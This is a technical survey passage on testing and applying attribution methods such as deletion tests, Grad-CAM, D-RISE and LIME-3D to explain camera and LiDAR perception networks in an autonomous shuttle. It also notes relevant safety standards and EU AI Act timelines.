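The two detectors from the earlier comparison of attribution methods show why evaluators use both tests. One detector needs both the head and the arm, and the other needs only one of them. A third part, the van, affects neither detector. A correct ranking of the parts puts the van last, while a faulty one puts it above the arm.

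| Ranking | Both cues needed: deletion / insertion | Either cue enough: deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Head, arm, van (correct) | 0.17 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.83 |
| Head, van, arm (faulty) | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.83 |

For the detector that needs both cues, the deletion test doesn't reveal the fault, because removing the head already brings the score to zero. For the other detector, the insertion test doesn't reveal it, because the head alone brings the score to its maximum. The table also shows that an area means little by itself, since a deletion area of 0.50 is the best possible result for the second detector but would be very poor for the first.

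Both tests use only the order of the attributions, so they can't detect scores that are in the right order but far too large. They also depend on how the evaluator removes parts of the input, which can go wrong in different ways for pixels, words and laser points. If the test and the attribution method use the same baseline, the test tends to favour that method.

**The randomised-weights check** tests whether an explanation depends on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The evaluator computes a heatmap for the trained network, then replaces the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first, until the whole network is random. After each replacement, she computes a new heatmap and measures how similar it is to the original, for example by rank correlation. A random network can't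 recognise pedestrians, so a faithful heatmap should change substantially.

Plain gradients passed this check, but guided backpropagation, which sends only positive signals backwards through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the higher layers were randomised. Such maps mostly trace edges in the image, which can look convincing because a reviewer hopes to see the outline of a pedestrian.

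Failing the check is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little, because a pattern generated from a checksum of the weights would also change completely with every new set of weights and explain nothing. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the shape of the input can remain visible in the map whatever the weights are.

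**Repeatability** is simple to test for methods that use random samples, such as LIME and most approximations of Shapley values. The evaluator explains the same output several times with different random seeds and compares the rankings. Suppose the effect of adding the pedestrian's arm varies between random orders with a standard deviation of 0.2. An average over 100 orders then has a standard error of 0.02, so it can't reliably separate a part that contributes 0.10 from one that contributes 0.09. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, which is a problem if the shuttle has to produce the explanation while driving.

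A method that uses no random samples always passes this test, so the evaluator also makes small changes to the input, such as adding sensor noise. She keeps the changes that barely affect the score and checks whether the explanation stays similar. She also has to test faithfulness, because a method that returned the same heatmap for every scene would be perfectly stable.

The two requirements can conflict. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven about attributions that change continuously with the input. Near the boundary between two decisions, such attributions can fail to show which change to the input would alter the decision, because the correct answer switches abruptly there. An engineer should therefore not require explanations to change smoothly in scenes where the shuttle's choice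 between braking and driving on is close.

**Planted ground truth** gives the evaluator a known answer to check explanations against. For example, she adds a small square to every training image that contains a pedestrian and to no other image, then trains a detector. She removes the square from images of pedestrians and adds it to empty streets to confirm that the detector relies on it. If the detector's output follows the square, a faithful heatmap should highlight it. If the square covers 1% of the image, a random map would have its highest score there about 1% of the time, so a much higher rate is evidence for the explanation method.

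The confirmation step is essential because the detector might ignore the square and use the pedestrian's body, and a heatmap that leaves out the square would then be correct. A method that finds a planted square may also fail on natural cues such as a wet road or low sun, because their influence is spread over the whole image, while a square has sharp edges and a fixed position.

### The impossibility results for attribution

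An evaluator can also measure directly how a network's output depends on its input, by changing the input and watching the output. Bilodeau and colleagues did this with eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test examples. For each example, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, to find out whether raising the feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then checked whether attributions predicted these results.

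Integrated gradients and Shapley values did little better than random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, all five methods did about as well as guessing.

The paper's main theorem helps explain why. It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get alone.

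One feature is enough to show the problem. Let $x$ be the contrast between the pedestrian and her background, from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0 and a present value of 1. Compare two detectors:

$$f_1(x) = 0.5x \qquad\qquad f_2(x) = \min(2x,\ 1.5 - x)$$

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the present contrast, so any complete method attributes 0.5 to contrast in both. If light fog lowers the contrast to 0.9, the first detector's score falls to 0.45, while the second's rises to 0.6. An engineer can't tell from the attribution which of these will happen.

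The theorem generalizes this example. An engineer wants to distinguish two ways in which a network might respond to changes near the present input, such as a rising score and a falling one. For any two such responses, the proof constructs two networks that respond in these different ways and receive the same attribution for the feature. Any rule for deciding between the responses from the attribution alone therefore satisfies

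$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity here is the lowest probability that the rule gives a correct verdict, taken over all networks with the first response. Sensitivity is the same measure for networks with the second response. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on each, and no rule can exceed 0.5 on both.

The two conditions are mild: the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of possible networks must be rich enough to include certain simple piecewise-linear functions. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions are reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for random functions of the simple form $ax^n - x$, with suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution is wrong 25% to 50% of the time as a guide to whether the output is rising or falling.

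Attributions still have meaning. In the fog example, the score did rise by 0.5 from zero contrast to the present contrast, and that figure is wrong only as a prediction of what a small change would do. The theorem also doesn't apply to occlusion, whose scores need not add up to the difference in output, and plain gradients are provably reliable for sufficiently small changes.

The theorem concerns the worst network in a large class, so it also doesn't prove that any particular trained detector is one of the bad cases. The experiments suggest that real networks are affected, but those on images tested single pixels, ten at a time, which is not how people read a heatmap. The theorem also covers larger regions, because it extends to groups of features, but how badly it affects heatmaps of whole objects in practice is less clear.

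Finally, the theorem assumes that the engineer sees only the attribution. If she can also run the network, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that she simply try the changes she cares about. Suppose that the output can't change faster than some rate $L$, and that she wants to find any change larger than $\varepsilon$ when one feature varies within a range $\delta$. Their method runs the network at $n$ random values in that range, and its chance of finding such a change is

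$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a chance of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten pixels take roughly 20,000. That is feasible during design or after an accident, but not while the shuttle is driving. Direct runs are therefore the better evidence for a specific claim in a safety case, such as that light fog won't hide a pedestrian, and an attribution can help choose which claims to check.

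*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, that a separate score for each feature can fail to represent even very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues, it also has a positive result for attributions that score groups of features. For the detector that needs both cues, a score for "head and arm together" would likewise describe the behaviour better than any division of the credit between them. This positive result doesn't contradict the theorem about groups above, which concerns predicting the effect of a change.

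### Standards and law in December 2026

Kuznietsov and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, was not developed specifically for networks that learn from data. ISO 21448 requires measurable acceptance criteria for each hazard but doesn't define them for AI. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

In aviation, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explainability and assurance of the learning process as foundations. Issue 2 of the guidance, dated March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and a proposed Issue 3 adds advanced automation. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists a separate rulemaking task on trustworthy AI.

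The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 13*), but it doesn't prescribe an explanation method. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

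Article 13 will then apply directly to medical devices, unless the Commission limits it because medical law already gives equivalent protection. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars, trains, aircraft or, since the Omnibus, machinery. The laws for each sector are supposed to adopt corresponding requirements, so the shuttle's developers will have to look for theirs in vehicle law.

Technical detail is also scarce. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

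## Camera images: explaining detections and segmentations

The first heatmap methods explained image classifiers, which output one score per class for the whole image. A detector outputs many boxes, each with its own class scores, and a segmentation network outputs a label for every pixel. If a detector finds twenty pedestrians at a crossing, each detection has its own explanation, and an engineer who asks about the woman behind a van needs the explanation for her box.

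### Grad-CAM for a single box

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built their heatmaps from feature maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional network computes on the way to its output. Each feature map $A^k$ responds to some pattern, such as a rounded outline, at each position $(i,j)$. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ at every position, averages it over all $Z$ positions to get one weight per feature map, adds up the weighted maps and drops negative values:

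$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

In the networks of that time, the result was a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells.

The averaging is harmless for a classifier, but for a detector it can highlight objects other than the one being explained. Suppose a feature map responds to heads and has the value 1 at two positions, one for the woman behind the van and one for a man across the street. The score of her box depends only on the position of her head, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 at his. Grad-CAM averages these to a weight of 0.5 and multiplies the whole map by it, so both heads get a value of 0.5. Petsiuk and colleagues found this effect in the detector YOLOv3, where a Grad-CAM map for one person marked all similar objects in the picture.

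Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, skip the averaging and multiply position by position:

$$H = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\Big)\circ A^k\Big)$$

$Y$ is any single number from one detection, such as its class score or a box coordinate. $\Phi$ smooths the gradient over a neighbourhood that depends on the object's size. In the example, her head now gets a value near 1 and his head gets a value near 0.

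In a crowd, the map can still highlight parts of the next person. Zhao and Chan also retrain the detector so that its maps for different people differ, which helps it separate people who overlap. But the new maps describe the retrained detector, so they don't help investigate a detector already on the road.

### Random masking: D-RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, explained classifiers by covering random parts of a picture thousands of times. D-RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues published in 2020, does the same for one detection $d_t$:

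1. The program fills a 16 by 16 grid with random ones and zeros, enlarges it to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. The result is a mask $M_i$.
2. It multiplies the image by the mask, which hides about half of it, and runs the detector.
3. It compares every candidate box $d_j$ with $d_t$ and keeps the highest similarity as the weight $w_i$ of that mask.
4. After $N$ masks, it adds them all up, each multiplied by its weight.

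The similarity is the product of box overlap, class similarity and objectness described earlier. In full, the score is

$$s(d_t,d_j)=\mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j,\qquad w_i=\max_j\, s(d_t,d_j),\qquad H=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iM_i$$

where $L$ is a box, $P$ a list of class probabilities, $O_j$ the candidate's objectness and IoU the overlap of two boxes.

D-RISE needs $N$ forward passes, or complete runs of the detector, one for each mask. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN, however many objects the analyst asked about. The shuttle records about 700 new frames in the time D-RISE takes to process one image with YOLOv3.

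A D-RISE map needs careful reading because its values don't start at zero. A pixel with no influence on the detection is visible in about half of the masks, so it receives about half of the total weight, while a pixel without which the detection disappears receives all of it. The most important pixels therefore score only about twice as high as irrelevant ones, and random variation between masks shows up as speckles in the background.

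The grid also limits the detail. On the shuttle's 1920 by 1080 image, one cell covers 120 by 68 pixels, so a distant pedestrian's head and arm may share a cell. A 30 by 30 grid has smaller cells, but Petsiuk and colleagues report that it needs more masks.

One test of D-RISE used a planted cue, a coloured dot on one corner of every box around a fire hydrant in the training images. When the dot was moved to an empty part of a test image, the detector could report a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The evidence is a set of example images and an average map for the class, with no success rate. On ordinary photographs, D-RISE showed that detectors also use context, such as the tap above a sink. The annotators had left taps out of the "sink" boxes, so a map that extends beyond the box doesn't always indicate a fault.

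### Relevance propagation from one detection

Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass through the network, and the analyst chooses where that pass starts. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* starts from the class score of the chosen box and sets every other output to zero. The result explains the box's class but not its position.

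*Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) notes that there is no best practice for applying the method to detectors. It offers three starting points: one detection, a selection of objects, or all positive outputs before the detector removes duplicate boxes. The third can be used to find out what the network used in the whole picture, but it again mixes the explanations for all the pedestrians.

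Each new type of layer also needs a rule. PIDNet, a fast segmentation network, contains layers in which one branch acts as a gate for another. The output is $x \cdot \sigma(g)$, where $\sigma(g)$ lies between 0 and 1. Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, assign all the relevance to the signal $x$ and none to the gate $g$. They argue that the gate only modulates the signal, so its effect is already part of the output. This keeps the total relevance constant, but if an object's surroundings influence the output only by opening the gate, they receive no relevance.

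In their work on drone images of floods, YOLOv6 also mistook a roof window for a white car. A heatmap could have marked the window without explaining the mistake. They traced relevance to internal features and found that the network had relied unusually heavily on a feature for the side windows of white vehicles.

### Comparisons on current detectors

Many current detectors are transformers of the DETR family. They contain a fixed number of "object queries", each of which collects information from the image and can become one detection. Cross-attention weights determine how much a query takes from each position. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) turns these weights into a heatmap. It finds the query that best matches the object, reads its weights in six successive layers and merges them, favouring positions with high weights in every layer. This requires no gradients and no extra runs of the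 detector.

They compared EIVE with five other methods on five such detectors, using everyday photographs (COCO), night scenes (ExDark) and street scenes (Cityscapes). D-RISE, one of the five methods, used 2,000 masks. Another, Visual Precision Search (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024, *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*), divides the image into regions and ranks them one at a time. At each step it adds the region that most helps the detection when only the chosen regions are visible and most harms it when they are hidden. With 50 regions, as in this comparison, the search tries 1,275 combinations and runs the detector twice for each.

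The table shows results for the Deformable DETR detector on street scenes. The pointing score is the share of maps whose highest value lies on the object.

| Method | Insertion, class score (higher is better) | Deletion, class score (lower is better) | Pointing | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | 0.212 | 2% | 0.53 |
| ODAM | 0.139 | 0.153 | 65% | 0.54 |
| D-RISE | 0.171 | 0.142 | 46% | 16.0 |
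| Visual Precision Search | 0.087 | 0.163 | 10% | 238 |
| EIVE | 0.235 | 0.156 | 99.8% | 0.37 |

Grad-CAM clearly does badly on single boxes, but the order of the other methods is less certain. D-RISE has the best deletion score here. On COCO with the detector DINO, ODAM beats EIVE at pointing by 82% to 73%. With the original DETR on street scenes, all insertion scores were between 0.002 and 0.011, so the ranking there means little. Pointing accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness, because if a detector relies on the stripes of the crossing, its map should highlight the stripes rather than the detected object.

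The two papers also disagree about Visual Precision Search. Chen and colleagues tested it with 100 regions on Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a text prompt along with the image, and its maps pointed at the object in 99% of cases. Xiang and colleagues got between 6% and 44%. The detectors and the number of regions differ, but the new method performs best in both papers, and a comparison by researchers without a method of their own would be more informative. Chen and colleagues also found gradient methods weak on Grounding DINO. They attribute this to the fusion of text and image inside the network, which makes the gradient depend on both.

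*PIEDet* (2026) raises the familiar objection that methods like ODAM and D-RISE work separately from the detector's own decision process. EIVE uses numbers from that process, but its map may still be unfaithful. Earlier layers have already mixed information from elsewhere in the image into each position before a query reads it, so a high weight on the pedestrian's position doesn't prove that the information came from her pixels.

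Xiang and colleagues also show an example in which the detector labelled a person "bed", with the attention spread over a quilt and a pillow. Covering the pillow to see whether the label changes would be a stronger test.

EIVE took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object on COCO, so it could explain one object within the shuttle's tenth of a second per frame. On the larger street images, it took more than 0.3 seconds.

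### Segmentation: one label per pixel

A separate map for each output pixel of the shuttle's camera image would mean about two million maps. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) calls this neither convenient nor meaningful for brain scans. Researchers instead combine the output pixels into one number and explain that. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, use the average probability of class $c$ inside a chosen region $M$:

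$$s_c(x,M)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}p_c(j)$$

Here $|M|$ is the number of pixels in the region and $p_c(j)$ is the probability of the class at pixel $j$. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) instead averages the raw class scores over the entire output, to keep as much information as possible. That would be a poor choice for the shuttle, because a pedestrian who covers 2,000 pixels makes up 0.1% of the average, so the map would mostly explain the scores at road and sky pixels.

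The older methods apply again once there is a region and a score, but they have the same weakness as before. According to *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024), Grad-CAM's averaging over positions may not suit a small region, and it isn't obvious which layer's feature maps to use.

Sakib and colleagues compared four methods on three segmentation networks and two photograph collections. Within the region, they covered the 20% of pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far $s_c$ fell. Occlusion on a 14 by 14 grid produced the largest falls. A position-by-position version of Grad-CAM was the fastest, and its attributions changed least under noise, blur and similar disturbances. Their combination of the two caused larger falls than this version of Grad-CAM in all 17 runs but was much slower. Occlusion's success is unsurprising because the test measures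 almost exactly what occlusion computes. Occlusion's fixed grid can also miss thin structures, which for the shuttle might include a pedestrian's arm.

They also covered the highest-scoring pixels *outside* the region. For one network, DeepLabV3, this changed the region's score by about 257% on average when the gradient method chose the pixels. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so in some images covering these pixels must have raised the score, meaning they had counted against the label.

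Explanation maps for segmentation can also be uninformative without being wrong. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias* reports that they often just resemble the predicted mask. If a map only highlights the pedestrian, an engineer learns little from it that the mask didn't already show. The useful maps are exceptions that highlight something outside the object, such as one showing that a network used a hurdle to segment a horse.

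### What a covered patch adds to the picture

Occlusion, D-RISE and the deletion test all have to put something in place of the pixels they remove.

| Filling | What remains or appears | Possible effect on the shuttle's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A dark shape with its own edges | The patch resembles a tyre, a shadow or a dark coat |
| Blur | Colours and rough outline | An upright blob still counts as a person, so her head seems unimportant |
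| Inpainting (a second network paints in a likely background) | Realistic but invented content | The second network extends the van, or paints another head |

Inpainting produces the most natural images, but the attribution then depends on the inpainting network as well as the network being explained, and the engineer has to check the inpainted regions.

Engineers can also choose a baseline by accident. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that multiplying an image by a mask amounts to choosing a baseline of zero. Programs usually subtract an average colour from the image before the network receives it. Zero means black if the program applies the mask before this subtraction, and the average colour if it applies the mask after it. Two engineers who both report "D-RISE with 5,000 masks" may therefore have used different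 baselines without knowing it.

Such details can change which method looks best. On a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that the ranking of explanation methods depended strongly on the evaluation protocol. The study covers only one task and one moderately accurate network, but its result is a reason to repeat an important explanation with at least two fillings. It also helps to place a patch on the empty road beside the pedestrian as a control. If that lowers her score as much as a patch on her head does, the detector is reacting to the patch itself.

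### Missed objects

An analyst can run D-RISE on a hand-drawn box around a missed pedestrian, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose the nearest candidate box has an overlap of 0.6, a class similarity of 0.5 and an objectness of 0.1, so the similarity is 0.03. Hiding the van raises the objectness to 0.3 and the similarity to 0.09. Over 5,000 masks, the total for a pixel with no influence is 150, but the total for a pixel on the van is only 75, because the similarity is low when the van is visible. On the usual colour scale, the van is then the bluest part of the map and looks irrelevant, although it caused the miss. To correct this, the analyst can score each pixel by the average similarity when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden, which gives the van −0.06.

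The analyst also needs the detector's low-scoring candidates. If a supplier's product returns only the final list of objects, most masks will have a weight at or near zero, and the map will be mostly noise.

Chen and colleagues measured how often explanations helped Grounding DINO detect objects it had missed. They used each method's ranking to show the detector only part of the image, then counted the missed objects that it detected above its normal threshold. On COCO, Visual Precision Search recovered 41% of them, D-RISE 27% and ODAM 14%. On rare object classes, the figures were 30%, 19% and 5%. In the recovered cases, the object itself contained enough evidence, and something else in the picture had interfered with detection. But a partly hidden image is unnatural, and some objects may have been detected because the filling in the hidden areas gave them a clear outline.

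The choice of box also makes the map uncertain. If the pedestrian's whole body would measure 40 by 120 pixels but only a 30 by 40 area is visible, a candidate that fits the visible part perfectly has an overlap of 0.25 with a box around the whole body. The analyst's decision about where the pedestrian's hidden legs end therefore affects every weight in the map. Even with the right box, the map doesn't show at which step the detector lost the pedestrian. In most of the misses that Miller and colleagues traced, the detector had scored a good box as background, but in others it had deleted the box later. The same bright patch on the pedestrian's head would be compatible with both.

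## Point clouds: explaining decisions made from LiDAR

The 14 laser points on the pedestrian can arrive in any order, so a network can't process them with layers that rely on neighbouring pixels. Most studies of explanations for point clouds use PointNet, a network that processes each point separately and then combines the results regardless of order. How it combines these results also affects which points get credit in an explanation.

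### Maximum pooling and critical points

PointNet passes each point $p_i$ through the same small network, which turns its coordinates into $K$ numbers, one for each of $K$ channels. It then keeps only the highest value in each channel, a step called maximum pooling. Meyer and Reitmann (2026), in *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification*, explain that this works because the maximum of a set doesn't depend on the order of its members:

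$$z_k = \max_i h_k(p_i), \qquad y = g(z_1, \dots, z_K)$$

Here $h_k(p_i)$ is the value of point $i$ in channel $k$, and $g$ is a further network that computes the class score $y$.

Suppose the pedestrian had only four laser points, the network had three channels, and the score for "pedestrian" were the sum of the three channels' maxima. In the table, the gradient column counts the channels in which a point supplies the maximum, and the Shapley values are calculated with an empty cloud scoring zero.

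| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Gradient | Fall if deleted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Shoulder | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Elbow | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Hand | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The maxima are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, so the score is 2.40. The shoulder supplies none of them, so its gradient is zero. The head has the same gradient as the elbow, but deleting it lowers the score by only 0.02, because the shoulder then supplies 0.88 in channel 1. Deleting both the head and the shoulder lowers the score by 0.70, more than deleting the elbow or the hand. The shoulder's Shapley value is even higher than the head's, because the shoulder would contribute more in channels 2 and 3 if the elbow and the hand were missing. The shoulder would therefore look irrelevant in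 a gradient map, and both the head and the shoulder would look irrelevant in a deletion map.

Critical points are those that supply the maximum in at least one channel, so there can't be more of them than channels. Deleting all the other points leaves the pooled values unchanged. (The full PointNet first aligns the cloud with two small networks that do their own pooling, so a point can also matter there.) Meyer and Reitmann use critical points to speed up classification. Their filter reduces clouds of 1,024 points to between 40 and 60, and the classifier still labels 88.36% of objects correctly, at about 50 clouds a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-power computer. Explaining a decision by listing its critical points takes very little compute, but the list doesn't show which of them have near-equal substitutes among the other points.

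### Why image methods do not carry over

Grad-CAM computes a coarse grid of scores and enlarges it to cover the image. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations*, Tayyub, Sarmad and Schönborn (2022) point out that this fails for networks such as PointNet++, which sample and group points from layer to layer. The last layer then has fewer points than the input, and there is no grid for interpolating the missing scores.

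A scan is also denser near the scanner than far from it. At distance $r$, two neighbouring laser rays hit a surface facing the scanner about $r\tan\alpha$ apart, where $\alpha$ is the angle between them. With a ray every 0.2 degrees, the points are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. The number of points on a surface falls with the square of the distance, so the pedestrian with 14 points would have about 56 at half the distance and three or four at twice that distance. Scores per point therefore aren't comparable between a near pedestrian and a distant one.

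Empty space carries information too, but it contains no points to score. Tayyub and colleagues trained networks to distinguish flanges, the metal rings that join pipes, with four holes from flanges with eight. On a four-hole flange, the heatmap for PointNet++ was brightest on the solid stretches between the holes. They conclude that the network had learned to detect the absence of holes. This is plausible, but cutting extra holes into those stretches would test it better than looking at the map.

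### What it means to remove a laser point

A laser point has no equivalent of a black pixel, so the analyst has to choose what it means for a point to be "absent". Different choices correspond to different physical situations, though some don't correspond to any.

| Choice | What the network receives | Closest physical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the points | A gap, with the laser shadow behind it still empty | A dark coat or wet surface returns too little light |
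| Move them to the centre of the cloud | A dense lump in the middle | None |
| Move them back along their laser rays | Road or wall where the shadow was | The pedestrian isn't there |
| Move them forward along their laser rays | A surface closer to the scanner | Another object hides her |
| Move them onto a point that remains | Several copies of one point | None |
| Replace them with part of another object | A complete cloud with a foreign part | A different object that shares the remaining parts |

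Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, favour deleting points over setting their coordinates to zero or to an average, which they argue piles the points on top of each other and may itself affect the output. PointNet allows deletion because maximum pooling works with any number of points. But if the pedestrian were absent, the laser would have continued to the road behind her and produced points there. Deleting her points leaves that area empty, so a detector may still respond to the empty shadow behind her.

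Moving points along the ray avoids this problem. A point is $p = o + ru$, where $o$ is the scanner's position, $u$ is the direction of the ray and $r$ is the measured distance. The analyst replaces $r$ with the distance to the next surface. This seems the best choice for testing whether the shuttle would have braked without the pedestrian. However, the scan doesn't contain the distance to a surface she was hiding, so the analyst has to estimate it from neighbouring rays or from a scan taken before she arrived.

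Moving points to the centre was an early choice for single objects, on the assumption that the middle of a shape is uninformative. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, argue that this holds only for clouds made from computer-aided design (CAD) models. In a real scan, points inside an object can be important, such as those on a driver scanned through a side window. Moving points to the centre can also cause problems with CAD models. When Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, moved the seat and backrest of a chair to the centre, the points formed a lump between the legs.

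Mulawade and colleagues instead move the points onto a randomly chosen point of the remaining shape. For an airplane without its wings, the choice of point made no difference to any of the network's 16 outputs. In PointNet this is bound to happen, because a copy of an existing point has the same channel values as the original and can't raise any channel's maximum. Moving the points therefore has the same effect as deleting them, though the paper takes the result as support for its method. A network that averages over points or counts neighbours might respond differently.

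### Scores for points and for regions

Tayyub and colleagues' method, APE, adapts Grad-CAM to point clouds. It scores the points that remain at the last layer, removes them from the cloud and runs the network again, repeating until every point has a score. A second loop removes the lowest-scoring points and recomputes the scores of the rest, which can reveal parts that the first map missed. For a table, the first map highlighted one leg, and later maps highlighted all four.

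In a deletion test on PointNet, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.90 for plain gradients and 0.53 for APE (smaller is better). Plain gradients may have done badly because, as in the four-point example, they pick out the points that supply the maxima, and near-equal neighbours can replace those points. On PointNet++, the scores were almost the same, at 0.70 for plain gradients and 0.68 for APE. APE may also have benefited from removing points the same way the test does, by moving them to the centre.

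Removing whole regions is a more direct remedy for replaceable points. Tan and Kotthaus do this with LIME in a method called LIME-3D. The program picks starting points as far apart as possible and groups all points around them into clusters, usually 128. It then fits LIME's weighted sum to 1,000 copies of the cloud with randomly chosen clusters deleted.

Tan and Kotthaus tested LIME-3D on PointNet with 1,000 objects from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 CAD models in 40 classes. Their measure compares how removing clusters with positive attributions and removing clusters with negative ones affect the class score, each relative to random removal. It equals 1 if the two score curves move in exactly opposite directions. With 15% of the points removed, LIME-3D scored 0.62 and integrated gradients 0.48, while KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, scored −0.21 and plain gradients −0.57.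 Tan and Kotthaus think KernelSHAP scored poorly because it gives large weights to copies with only one cluster left, which no longer resemble the object.

The test deletes points, as LIME-3D does, so it probably favours that method. The weighted sum also fit poorly in absolute terms, reproducing only about 35% of the variation in the network's score. This limits how well its coefficients describe the network.

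The maps were more convincing for finding faults. PointNet misclassified some bathtubs, and the highest attributions were on the tap. Tan and Kotthaus suspect that few bathtubs in the training data had taps. Deleting the tap and running the network again would confirm or refute this.

Changing the weights in LIME made little difference in one test. Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE*, weight each copy by how much the distribution of its points differs from that of the original cloud. They measured the fit on a single airplane from ModelNet40, using PointNet. With 32 clusters, the adjusted share of variation that the weighted sum explained rose from 0.513 with LIME to at most 0.524, and the heatmaps were identical.

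One version of SMILE, based on the Anderson–Darling distance, had an average error of about seven billionths, compared with 0.0008 for LIME. The typical size of the errors was the same for both methods. SMILE's near-zero average probably means only that the weights were nearly equal, because positive and negative errors cancel in any ordinary regression with equal weights. When Ahmadi and colleagues inserted a ball of 30 extra points at ten places on the airplane, the average overlap between the new and original highlighted regions was 0.78 out of 1 for both methods.

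Their analysis of the "person" class is more relevant to the shuttle. ModelNet40 has only 18 people in its test set, and PointNet recognized 11 of them. Most of the figures hold something like a sword or a gun, and SMILE highlighted these objects on the correctly classified figures. The network struggled to recognize people in ordinary poses who held nothing. Seven errors are too few to prove that the lack of an object caused them, but a pedestrian detector that relied on such objects would often miss people at a crossing.

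Region-based explanations also depend on how the analyst draws the regions. A cluster can contain both points that count for the label and points that count against it, and their effects then cancel. When Mulawade and colleagues divided a chair into three clusters, the top of the chair was the most important, but with more clusters the highest scores moved to a corner of the seat and the bottom of one leg.

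They therefore use a second network to divide the object into parts that people can name, such as wings or wheels. The program removes one part and records the absolute change in the class score, or keeps only that part and removes everything else. Because the change is absolute, a part that counts against the label looks the same as one that counts for it.

Named parts make some results easier to understand. Removing the wings had the largest effect for airplanes with two engines, but for those with four, removing the fuselage did. Mulawade and colleagues suggest this is because the four remaining engines still outline where the wings were. They give examples but no benchmark scores. The segmentation networks were only 65% to 80% accurate, and the program chooses among them by the predicted class, so if the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign, the program will look for the parts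 of a sign.

### Comparison with training examples

An attribution shows which part of the input a network relied on, but not how the network interpreted it. *XSPLAIN* (Galus, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) adds examples from the training data, giving explanations such as "this part resembles the ear cup of those headphones". The method is mainly for Gaussian splats, which represent an object as a cloud of small translucent ellipsoids, but it also works on plain points.

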